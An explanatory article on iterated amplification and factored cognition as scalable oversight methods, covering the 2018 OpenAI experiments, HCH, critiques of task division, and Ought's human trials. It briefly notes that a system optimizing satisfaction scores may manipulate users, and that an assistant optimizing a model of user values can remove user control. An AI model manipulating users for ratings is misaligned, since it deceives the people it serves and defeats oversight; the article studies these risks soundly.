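# Open-ended tasks and human bias in iterated amplification: why some problems resist division, and how a supervisor's errors reach the trained system

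## How iterated amplification works and what it asks of the human

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that are too large or too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge. A human answers a question with help from several copies of the system being trained, each of which works on one part. The system then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the human repeats the process with copies of the improved system. The method is also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, then at OpenAI, described it in detail and reported the first experiments in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

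Iterated amplification is one of several scalable oversight methods, which let a weaker judge supervise a more capable model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes their common idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. Another such method is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge.

### The missing training signal

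A machine learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing, to improve. In Go, a program can provide this by counting the score. For labelling photographs or driving a car, a person can show the right behaviour or rate what the system does. Christiano and colleagues were interested in the remaining tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where one person can neither do the job nor take in enough of it to rate an attempt. They call these tasks "beyond human scale".

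One could judge an economic policy by waiting for several years of growth figures, but a system that gets one data point every few years learns very slowly. The usual alternative is a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with the real aim. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that optimizes hard for satisfaction scores may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

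Besides size, open-endedness is an obstacle. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by Ought, a research organisation that studied how machine learning could support deliberation, defines a task as open-ended when working out what success means is part of the task. Convincing Bob to buy a book is a closed task, because success depends only on whether he buys it. Finding a book that will help Bob is open-ended, because someone has to settle what he needs help with and which kinds of help he would value. An open-ended task has no agreed test of success and usually no known list of steps. This also makes the work hard to check. The outcome may take years to appear, and a good answer and a bad one can look equally plausible to a non-expert.

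A related term is the fuzzy task. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria that experts agree on. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise pictures of buses, even though nobody can write down exactly what defines one. Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks hard to supervise when human judgement on them is also systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, so consulting more physicists would not have helped.

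### The training loop

H is the human and X is the model in training. Amplify^H(X) is H working on a question with help from several copies of X. In iterated amplification, X learns from Amplify^H(X), which can do more than H can. Ordinarily, X would learn from H alone.

In the 2018 version the tasks all take the form of questions, and four processes run at the same time:

1. The system draws a question Q. H asks a subquestion Q₁ that would help, and X returns a subanswer A₁. This happens k times, with k fixed in advance, and then H works out an answer A to the original question. The system stores the whole transcript: Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A.
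2. A second model, H', trains on these transcripts. It learns to predict each decision that H made, which means the subquestions and the final answer. H' is the human predictor.
3. H' now stands in for H. It takes fresh questions, divides them, puts the pieces to X and combines what comes back, and the system saves each question with its final answer.
4. X trains on these question-answer pairs by ordinary supervised learning. It sees only Q and A, so it has to learn to get from one to the other directly.

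In the amplification step, the human works out an answer with the help of X. In the distillation step, X is trained to produce that answer unaided. This makes X slightly better, which makes the human and X together slightly better, so the target X is trained to match keeps moving ahead of what X can do alone.

H' reduces the human's workload, since training X takes more question-answer pairs than any person could produce. H' needs far fewer examples because it only has to choose subquestions and combine subanswers, not solve whole problems. But it must also predict how H would respond to X's answers, which change as X improves, so H has to keep supplying transcripts throughout training.

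Many real questions also come with a large body of material, such as a hundred-page design document for a question about the design's biggest risks. Christiano and colleagues let H look up small parts as needed instead of reading all of it, hoping that H can divide the question until each piece depends on an isolated fact. X, by contrast, takes in the entire context.

The designers use the tree of subquestions to generate training data, then discard it. The finished X may solve the problem quite differently, including with heuristics that treat it as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently is often much less efficient than considering them all together.

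### A worked example: powers of a permutation

A permutation σ of the numbers 1 to 64 is a fixed rule that sends each number to one of the 64, with no two going to the same one. σ(x) is the number that x goes to, and σᵏ(x) is the number reached by starting at x and applying σ k times. The task for X is to find σᵏ(x) for some k below 64.

H knows one rule, which comes in an even and an odd version:

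- σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))
- σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Applying σ an even number of times means doing half of the applications and then the same number again. An odd number takes one more step at the end. H can also look up any single value σ(x), which Christiano and colleagues call asking a primitive question, and the answer is always correct.

Suppose the question is σ¹³(5). Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H asks X for σ⁶(5), and X returns, say, 40. H then asks for σ⁶(40), and X returns 17. H looks up σ(17) and answers with the result, 22. The answer is correct if both of X's replies were. H doesn't know how X arrived at 40 and doesn't check it. H only decides how to divide the question and how to combine the replies.

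At the start of training X answers at random, so questions like this one come out wrong. But H can work out squares and cubes without X, using only look-ups, since σ²(x) is σ(σ(x)). Those answers are correct from the beginning, and X learns to copy them. Once X is reliable on powers 2 and 3, H can use the rule to answer powers 4 to 7 correctly, and X learns those. The next rounds cover powers 8 to 15, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63. Training covers all the powers in five rounds, and no one has to supply X with a correct answer to a hard question.

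Christiano and colleagues saw this order when they tracked accuracy separately for each of these levels. The composite's accuracy on squares and cubes quickly approached 100%, and the higher powers followed. They also found that the composite was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below, because each of the composite's answers depends on several correct replies from X. If X is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that needs two replies will be right about 96% of the time.

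H's rule already gives the answer, but X is trained because following the rule all the way down takes too many steps. Each halving of the power doubles the number of questions, and the full tree for σ⁶³(x) ends in 63 separate look-ups, as many as applying σ one step at a time would take. The trained X answers σ⁶³(x) directly.

### The 2018 experiment

Permutation powering was one of five tasks, all small algorithmic puzzles with known solutions that the researchers pretended not to know. For each task, the table gives the question, a simplified form of the division, and the total number of calls the researchers made to H during training.

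| Task | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k applications of σ? | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from earlier variables? | Look up the definition, evaluate the two variables in it, look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Find a vertex on the way to the labelled one and ask again from there | 20,000 |
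| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a directed graph? | Find the first vertex on the path, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all six-bit strings that match a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

To find the first vertex on a shortest path, H asks X that same question and gets a candidate. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour, and keeps whichever looks closer to the destination. The subquestion is no smaller than the original question, but comparing two guesses is enough to give an answer slightly better than X's own.

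For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of model by supervised learning on the true answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with what they called "at worst a modest slowdown", and used about twice the computation per question because the system had to generate its own targets. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. The two figures count different things, since a call to H shows how to divide a question and combine the replies, while a labelled example gives a solution. But the gap matters if a call to H takes up a person's time and no person can supply the solutions.

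However, H in these experiments was a hand-coded algorithm, not a person, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The results also don't settle whether a model could learn the messier divisions that a human would make. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), says the team left people out because a human training signal "introduces complications", which they planned to deal with later.

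The experiment was simplified in other ways too. Every task had a right answer, so the researchers could measure X's accuracy. The range of training questions already covered the subquestions H would ask, which the designer would have to ensure in a realistic setting. H also followed exact rules, such as the one for halving a power, which introduce no human bias. The experiment is good evidence that the loop can be stable and can progress from easy questions to hard ones when H's rules are sound, but it couldn't have revealed much about what happens when they aren't.

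### Factored cognition and HCH

Factored cognition means solving a problem through small, mostly self-contained pieces of work, each done by someone who need not know the whole. Whether thinking can be divided this way is a separate question from how to train a model. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each by their own clock but reply to you at once. This is one step of amplification. If each copy also has 100 assistants, the two levels contain 10,100 helpers with about 2,500 hours of thinking between them, more than a person does in a working year. But nobody has thought for longer than 15 minutes, and each copy starts with only what its question contains. Ought leaves open which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach no matter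 how many levels you add.

The idealised limit of this process is HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". In this deliberately circular definition, a human has access to a machine that answers every question exactly as that same human would with access to the machine. Expanding the definition gives an unlimited tree of humans, each able to pass subquestions to further copies. Nobody can build HCH, but it describes what the training aims at. Amplification is meant to approximate it, with X in place of the lower branches. People disagree about whether such a tree's answers should be trusted.

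### Two assumptions about the human

The key assumption, according to Christiano and colleagues, is that a human can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy alone. OpenAI's announcement splits this into two abilities. The human must be able to identify the smaller parts of a task. For example, "defend a collection of servers and routers" can be divided into questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The human must also be able to do the smallest pieces unaided, such as telling whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. These pieces are leaf questions, which are at the bottom of the tree and are not divided further.

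The argument for the assumption is mostly an analogy. Organisations regularly outperform individuals, and copies of X should be easier to coordinate than people because they have no careers or politics. The division also only has to help a little. Christiano and colleagues sketch how copies of X might divide up a choice between two transit system designs, but they leave a convincing demonstration to future work. Eight years later, Bowkis and colleagues say it is still unclear whether amplification and related methods work on fuzzy research tasks that are hard to supervise. They point out that some of the pieces will themselves be fuzzy, and that dividing a task is useful only if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

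The method also assumes that the human's choices define the right goal. Like iterated amplification, AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess, uses a stronger composite (its network plus a search) to train the network. But the rules of the game determine who won, so a bad idea eventually loses games. Iterated amplification has no such external check. What counts as a good answer is implicit in how H combines the subanswers, a step called recombination that usually involves value judgements as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues want X to learn these values along with its skill, but X has no way to separate them from H's mistakes.

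How much harm a mistake does depends on whether it is random or systematic. Random errors vary from one judgement to the next, while a systematic error, or bias, goes in the same direction each time or is shared by all the judges. A UK AISI post, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats the human as a function from each question to a probability distribution over answers. A protocol can overcome random errors by taking enough samples from that distribution, but if the human is systematically wrong on a question, the protocol has to find different questions to ask.

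Suppose eleven judges answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 92% of the time. If a common misconception lowers each judge's chance to 30% on another question, the majority will be right only about 8% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single judge.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues argue in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. One of the most familiar is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In iterated amplification, such an error would become part of X's training target, and the loop has no outside measure of success that would let anyone notice it.

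## Choosing subquestions when the task is open-ended

A task is easy to divide when it meets three conditions. Each subquestion is easier to answer correctly than the original question, not just shorter to state. Someone who sees only the subquestion can answer it. There is also a known rule for combining the subanswers into an answer to the original question. Permutation powering meets all three conditions. σ⁶(5) is easier to find than σ¹³(5), X can find it without knowing why H wants it, and H has a rule for using the reply. Open-ended tasks usually meet these conditions only in some parts.

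### Comparing two transit systems

Christiano and colleagues' most detailed example of an open-ended task is comparing two designs for a public transit system. H asks which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what risks or problems each has. The paper then divides the usefulness and cost questions two levels further.

Construction cost is the easiest part to divide. H asks which past projects are comparable and what they cost, then how the new project differs from them. Suppose three comparable lines cost $80 million, $95 million and $110 million per kilometre. The new line is 12 kilometres long and has two extra underground stations at $150 million each. The average of $95 million per kilometre gives $1.14 billion for the line, and the stations bring the total to $1.44 billion. A worker can look up what an old line cost without knowing anything about the new one, and combining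 the figures takes only arithmetic. Someone still has to judge which projects are comparable, but anyone can read the list and object to an item.

Forecasting how many people will use each system is a smaller task than comparing the designs, but it can't be done separately from estimating waiting times. More people use a line when the waits are short, and the waits get longer when more people use it. The paper puts usage and waiting times on separate branches, so whoever answers one has to guess the other. H could revise each estimate in turn until both stop changing, but that would take more questions than the tree shows.

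Another item under cost is to identify the social consequences of the transit system. This is hardly smaller than the original question, because you have to predict how a city will change around a new line, which is much of what made the comparison difficult.

The cost branch also includes the trade-off between immediate and distant costs. H can ask factual questions about interest rates and the return on other uses of the money, but the last item, "our intrinsic time preferences", has no factual answer. Suppose one design costs $40 million more to build but saves $100 million in thirty years. That saving is worth about $55 million today at a discount rate of 2% a year, which justifies the extra cost, but only about $17 million at 6%, which does not. The division has reduced a vague question to the choice of a discount rate, but that choice is still the value judgement H started with.

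The paper leaves the question about risks as one line and doesn't divide it. Subquestions would be hardest to list for this branch.

### Considerations nobody has listed

Electric trains produce magnetic fields that can disturb hospital scanners. A planner will ask how close each line runs to a hospital only if they already know about this problem, and careful answers about cost and capacity won't reveal it. H can ask many copies of X what might go wrong with each design, which may well give a longer list than H would have written alone. But nothing shows H when the list is complete, and copies of one model are likely to leave out the same things. H can't detect an omission from the finished comparison either, because it looks equally thorough with or without the missing item.

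A division can also lose something when no item is missing. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a post on what the method requires of the human, gives the example of an assistant answering "What action does the user want me to take?" A natural division is to ask what the user's values are, and then which action is best according to those values. The assistant then optimizes its action for an approximate model of the user's values, which may be wrong, and the user loses the control over the assistant that the original question preserved.

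### Divisions that need the insight first

In one puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. The obvious way to divide the problem is to place the first domino somewhere and ask whether the others can cover the rest. Each subquestion is slightly smaller, but the number of cases explodes. The problem becomes easy once the solver thinks about colours. Opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and since every domino covers one of each, the dominoes can't cover the board. The useful subquestions are how many squares of each colour remain and which colours a domino covers. Both are easy to answer, but thinking to ask them requires the insight that solves the problem.

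Intelligence tests show a similar pattern. When the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues split the problems in standard problem-solving tests into their parts beforehand, the problems became trivially easy, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *a core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021). The unit concludes that such tests measure the ability to organise a problem into separate, easily solved parts. This suggests that the leaf questions in iterated amplification may be easy to answer, but that choosing them may be hard for H. The researchers could split the problems because they knew the solutions, which H doesn't.

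Christiano and colleagues argue that dividing a task is strictly easier than solving it without X's help. This is true in the sense that a person who can solve the whole task can do so without asking any subquestions. But dividing may be only slightly easier, and in chess there is almost no difference.

When H lacks the insight a task needs, H can ask many copies of X for ideas and keep the best. H did this in the shortest-path task of the 2018 experiment, with two guesses at a time. That task was easier to search because the graphs had only two outgoing edges per vertex on average, so even a random guess was often right, and H could compare guesses by distance. A harder example, from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, is writing a paper on natural language processing that substantially advances the state of the art. Random ideas for such a paper are nearly always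 bad, and experts disagree about which of the others are good. Considering more proposals also makes H more likely to choose one that scores well because of a flaw in how H evaluates them.

### Skill that people can't put into instructions

Some skills are tacit, meaning people have them but can't explain them. *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* (Miton and DeDeo, 2022) describes practices whose principles are "neither obvious to an observer, nor known explicitly by experts". Translation is the usual example in discussions of iterated amplification.

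Suppose a British official replies to a proposal with "With respect, Minister". A good translator who reads the whole exchange knows that a disagreement is coming, and picks a phrase that signals this in the other language. A worker who sees only those three words will translate them as a courtesy. H could ask a subquestion about whether the phrase is sincere, but would think to ask it only after reading the passage and sensing its tone, which is the difficult part.

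*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* reports a general point made by the computer engineer Wei Dai, that people have implicit knowledge that helps them when they see a whole task, and not all of this knowledge can be broken into pieces. For example, a translator who has spent years working with whole sentences may only be able to apply that skill to whole sentences. The problem is worse in versions of the method that let H see only very small inputs, to protect H from text that might be manipulative. Christiano has speculated that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. These sets correspond to about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai concludes that learning from such small chunks produces an overly literal overseer, without common-sense understanding of language or independent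 judgement of what the user wants.

Christiano accepts that an overseer restricted in this way would translate less well than a person. He thinks this may be acceptable if the system learns a good policy for using outside information, including the expertise of human translators. He also expects that explicit reasoning can replace some tacit skill. His evidence is a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about what a picture shows. One debater says that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then supports the claim about ears with a simpler claim about lines and angles. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge looks at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that an honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify images by following the same steps in reverse. Three rounds are only anecdotal evidence. The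 game also relies on the judge being able to settle the argument by looking at a pixel, and two translators who disagree about the tone of a sentence may have no smaller fact to check.

Tacit skill can still pass from one person to another. In Miton and DeDeo's mathematical model of teaching, it does so accurately even though the expert can't say what the skill consists of. The human predictor H' likewise learns from H's decisions without needing an explanation, so training may copy the skill that H uses on a whole passage. The difficulty is in the amplification step, where H has to hand the work to assistants. If translating their fragments doesn't require the skill, H and the assistants together won't translate any better than H alone.

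### Findings that change the question

H asks subquestions one at a time and sees each answer before choosing the next, so a surprising answer can change what H asks afterwards, but not a branch that is already finished. Suppose H finishes the branch on usefulness, and the construction branch then finds that unstable ground rules out two of the planned stations. The answers about usefulness assumed that those stations would be built.

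Vaniver (2019) uses car design as an example. A designer considers each part separately, but also modifies the parts after learning what the others require. The work can be divided, but people working on different parts need to know what the others have learned. In a tree, questions go down and answers go up, and workers on different branches can't talk to each other. Vaniver expects much duplicated effort as a result. A shared notebook would help, but it would weaken an advantage of the tree, where an operator can read every message and see what each worker was responding to.

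Defenders of the method reply that H can simulate a link between two branches by rerunning one of them with the new information. This makes the tree much larger, but nobody intends to run the whole tree. The reply is sound as far as computation goes, but H still has to notice that the finding about the ground matters to the question about usefulness.

### Why a rough division might be enough

Christiano and colleagues' method doesn't require H to find good divisions. If ten copies together are just 10% better than one, X can still learn from them, and small gains can add up. If every round added 10% and distillation preserved all of it, X would be about 2.6 times as good after ten rounds. For the transit comparison, they suggest a fallback of giving a final copy of X whatever subanswers are available and asking it for a verdict. They expect this copy to outperform one that hasn't seen the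 subanswers.

The copies don't have to work at the same time, either. Many tasks are hard to divide among people because one part can't start until another is finished, and having ten people take turns would be slow. Copies of X can easily take turns. This also removes some of the trouble with findings that arrive late, as long as H asks the questions in a sensible order.

X may learn to treat the problem as a whole even if the division into subquestions is clumsy. But the method it learns is only a faster way to reach the answers that H and the copies produced together. If their translations always missed the disagreement in "With respect, Minister", training won't teach X to notice it.

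The claim by Christiano and colleagues that a division "just needs to help *at all*" depends on someone being able to tell whether it helped. In permutation powering, you can count the correct answers. The transit comparison has no such count, so extra subanswers could make a verdict worse without anyone noticing. If H receives an exact figure for construction and a vague paragraph about social consequences, H may give the figure too much weight, and the result will still look better researched than a guess.

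Vaniver raises the same problem about learning to divide tasks into subquestions. One way to improve the system is to ask it whether a particular division was good. But it is much harder to find out which style of thinking gives the best estimates than to find out, for example, how many golf balls fit in a Boeing 737. A system that uses its own style of thinking to judge that style may preserve its blind spots. Vaniver thinks the method might still work if it starts from a good enough human, but says this "relies on more luck than I would like".

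### The argument about organisations

The defence also relies on the success of human organisations. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, attacked this analogy in his August 2022 post *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*, which he labelled one-sided, saying his considered opinions were usually kinder. He calls HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy". He argues that most people in real bureaucracies are honestly trying to help, but coordination and good interfaces between people's work are scarce, so the bureaucracies work badly anyway. He also cites Ought's experiment with programmers working in relay, which went poorly.

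Wentworth's main example is a contract. He expects a business owner who is also a legal expert to write a much better one than an owner and a lawyer working together. The pair has trouble choosing subquestions because the owner doesn't know which clauses to ask about, and the lawyer doesn't know which of the owner's unstated wishes would matter to a clause. For centuries, people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but Wentworth sees no good general solution.

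One reply defended organisations by saying that, among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, a company's value when its founders sell or list it rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Wentworth answered that success leads to hiring more than hiring leads to success, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He also pointed out that a hundred people spend a hundred times as many hours as one person, and that one of them may do the hard part alone, but factored cognition requires the group to succeed when each person does only a small piece. Wentworth doesn't deny that some problems divide well, as assembly lines show, but he doubts that every subproblem of something like AI alignment does, and thinks a single exception could ruin the result.

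Dai, who is also sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth was too confident, because economists attribute most of the inefficiency in firms to people's differing interests, and copies of one person would have the same interests. Wentworth replied that the start-ups he had worked for, with about twenty people and broadly shared aims, had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter noted that copies of one model can all follow an elaborate protocol for sharing work, which someone has to design only once, while a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted this point, but said that if the method depends on such protocols, people should be testing them on humans now.

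He also said that a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he does alone. He was imagining colleagues who talk freely and don't split the work very finely, though taken literally his claim is the key assumption of iterated amplification. An engineer in the same discussion described teams of about ten people who explained things to each other constantly, because changing an algorithm is sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser. The engineer wrote that the project would collapse if they were replaced by a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time. The record of organisations is good evidence that people can divide hard problems into large, overlapping pieces when they talk a lot, but weak evidence that they can divide them into small pieces whose workers never talk.

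### What the tree costs

If each question has b subquestions and the tree is d levels deep, it has b<sup>d</sup> leaf questions. Ought measures how much work a method takes by counting its calls to a worker who has 15 minutes for a short task. With ten subquestions per question and six levels, there are a million leaves. At 15 minutes per leaf, answering one question takes 250,000 hours, or about 125 years for one person working full time. H deals with the obstacles above by asking more questions, for example by requesting a second list of risks or running a branch again, and this adds to the work. Going from ten subquestions to twelve at every level triples the number of leaves.

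Distillation avoids this because each training example needs only one level of the tree. In the 2018 experiments, an answer took between 3 and 10 calls to X and H', and the researchers trained on each answer about ten times before discarding it. If training uses 100,000 questions at each of six levels, with ten calls to X per question, it takes 6 million calls in total. Full six-level trees for just 100,000 questions would have 100 billion leaves. After training, X answers a new question in one call.

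The saving depends on whether X can learn the answers at every level. Suppose the task is to predict a property of a molecule, and H divides it into the steps of a quantum-mechanical simulation. The full tree would eventually get the right answer. But X would have to learn to give each intermediate result directly, which could be much harder than learning to predict the property from examples. If X can't learn a stage, every question above it receives bad subanswers, and the only remedy is to run that part of the tree in full.

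X also needs training on the kinds of subquestion H asks, which it had in the 2018 experiment. On an open-ended task, nobody can list the subquestions beforehand. When a finding about unstable ground leads H to ask something new, X may be no better at answering it than before training, and H then has to divide the question further.

Distillation reduces the thinking needed to answer a question, but someone still has to gather the facts. If a leaf question asks how many people wait at a particular bus stop, someone has to go and count them, and count again for the next city. Checking an answer also still takes work, because X doesn't keep the tree behind it. Anyone who wants to inspect the reasoning has to build at least part of a new tree. The method also takes up H's time, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more calls to H than their puzzles did, since just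 predicting H's decisions might take a high-quality language model.

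## What is lost when each worker sees only a part

H's limited time is also a reason to keep each piece of work short, since people can supply far more examples of ten minutes' work than of ten years' work. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model at OpenAI to summarise books and measured how long the work took people. A worker needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and over an hour to summarise it, but about six and a half minutes to read and summarise a short passage.

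Short tasks are also easier to check if they are self-contained. To check whether a paragraph mentions a placebo, you only have to read that paragraph. In a public question session, *ama ought* (2022), Ought's staff argued that small parts make a system easier to trust, because people who know what each part does can judge the system by its reasoning and not only by how good its final answers look.

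The limit is also useful in experiments with people, because a participant who can read everything may solve the whole task alone, and that success would be little evidence of how a tree performs when nobody sees everything.

A worker who sees only part of a task may lack a fact that would have changed the answer, and may not know that anything is missing. Trials by Ought and OpenAI between 2018 and 2021 give some idea of how serious this problem is.

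### Programmers in relay

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve puzzles in relay. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematical insight and working code. In a simple one, you count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. A second player, who had seen none of this, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone had the right answer, which the website could confirm. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

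Ought first reported that 98 people had signed up and spent about 47 hours in total on 281 attempts at 40 problems, solving four. (A later count has 103 players and 48 hours, with the same four solutions.) This is nearly 12 hours of work per solution, though that includes time spent on the 36 problems nobody finished. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five attempts, so each received at most 40 minutes of work, which might not have been enough for one person either. Ought hadn't run a rigorous comparison, so it concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient than one person working alone.

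One player later said that some problems were quick to understand, but others came with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried and gave no clear next step. In a few cases the player spent all ten minutes of a turn reading. The player made the most progress when someone had already left a well-defined task. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

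The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total. One line of their code set the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Each player had ten minutes, which wasn't long enough to find the mistake in a large program written by strangers. A programmer working alone could have made the same mistake, but would have known what each line was for. On another problem, 13 attempts produced an answer that was wrong by one part in a hundred million, which still didn't count as a solution. The relay did solve a problem called Prize Strings, where three players each built on the previous one's work.

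Wentworth, the critic of the analogy with organisations, heard a bleaker account from another participant, who said the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Such a solution counts as a success for the relay, but it isn't evidence that people can divide the work.

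The failures are hard to interpret too. Ought noted that players varied a lot in skill and that some couldn't have solved these problems alone. Players also needed several attempts to learn to spend part of their turn preparing for the next player, for example by restating the problem in simpler terms or writing a test for one piece of the code, and few played that often. The relay also differed from a tree of separate subquestions because players could open the original problem and all the notes, and only the time limit kept them from understanding everything.

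### Reading questions in ninety seconds

Around the same time, Ought tested the tree structure itself. It ran seven one-hour sessions with a web app called Mosaic, which showed each participant one subquestion at a time. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, and usually had 90 seconds per subquestion.

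A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours when they divided it, about twelve times as long. Since sessions lasted only an hour, the group finished few of the questions they started. Ought thought that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and more time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard" and hesitated to conclude more.

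The sessions changed how Ought limited context. The 90-second limit forced people to divide the work, but it made them frantic. Ought began to favour a limit on text instead, such as 400 characters in and 400 out, so that a worker could think as long as needed about a small amount of information. To save time, it introduced "oracles", participants who knew the full background and directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative. Oracles make larger questions practical, but they bring back some of the context that the experiment was supposed to withhold, and someone has to decide which subquestions are safe to give them.

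### Judging one step of an argument

In 2019 Ought switched from asking participants to produce answers to asking them to evaluate the work of experts. Its most detailed results, published in January 2020, came from an experiment with arguments about film reviews.

An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims supported by quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine each step.

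The judges never saw the review, and they judged only one step at a time. Some saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step of its argument passed.

Ought analysed 49 of these claim trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgements, 1,552 of them on full arguments of about four steps each. The rest were for comparison, from judges who saw either the claim alone or the claim with a few quotations but no subclaims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance at telling whether it was true.

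With the full arguments, called depth-2 trees, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. Its precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) was 0.91, and its recall (the share of true claims that it accepted) was 0.42. It was right about 34 of the 49 claims, an accuracy of 0.69. Ought cared most about precision because accepting a false claim seemed worse than rejecting a true one.

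However, the researchers chose two settings after seeing the data. One determined which judgement counted when judges disagreed, for example the median or something close to the lowest. The other was the threshold that this judgement had to exceed. Suppose four judges give a step 30%, 60%, 70% and 80%. If the lowest judgement counts and the threshold is 23%, the step passes. If the median counts and the threshold is 75%, the step fails, because the median is 65%. Ought reported how the same depth-2 judgements came out under several settings:

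| Judgement that counts | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile (close to the lowest) | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Somebody might reasonably have chosen the third setting beforehand. Its accuracy of 0.59 means 29 correct verdicts out of 49, whereas rejecting every claim unread would have given 25. The good results depended on relying on the most sceptical judge, which makes sense because the judges tended to believe what they read. On average they gave most steps more than 50%, even when the claim was false. They also disagreed widely about the same step. Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, called the method brittle in its current form, even for arguments of one to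 five steps.

Ought acknowledged that the results also didn't show a difference between deeper and shallower arguments. When judges saw the claim with quotations but no subclaims, the best settings gave an accuracy of 0.65, close to the 0.69 for deeper trees. Some judges of the deeper trees had also been allowed to read more text.

The experiment avoided an important difficulty of real tasks, because whoever divided the argument had already read the entire review. Ought had also told its experts to choose claims that suited a tree of this size, and the judges only had to recognise whether each piece was sound.

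### When the rest of the text changes the meaning

Ought examined each wrong verdict from the third setting in the table. One false claim that passed was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Someone who sees only these quotations will probably think of teenagers. Other parts of the review make clear that the critic meant immature adults in their twenties, and one of the activists is a college graduate.

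Ought described such cases with probabilities. If S is the false claim, q the quotation and t the full text of the review, then P(S | q) is above 0.6, but P(S | q, t) is below 0.1. The judge draws a sensible but wrong conclusion from an accurate quotation. Because every judge sees the same misleading words, the missing context causes a systematic error.

The second expert was meant to catch such problems, but could only reply with quotations of about 200 characters. Sometimes 300 characters would have been enough, but in other cases the necessary context was scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Ought suggested letting this expert reply with explanations as well. That would probably have fixed the example above, since "one of the activists has finished college" is short and easy to support. This failure therefore had more to do with the experiment's rules than with dividing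 the work.

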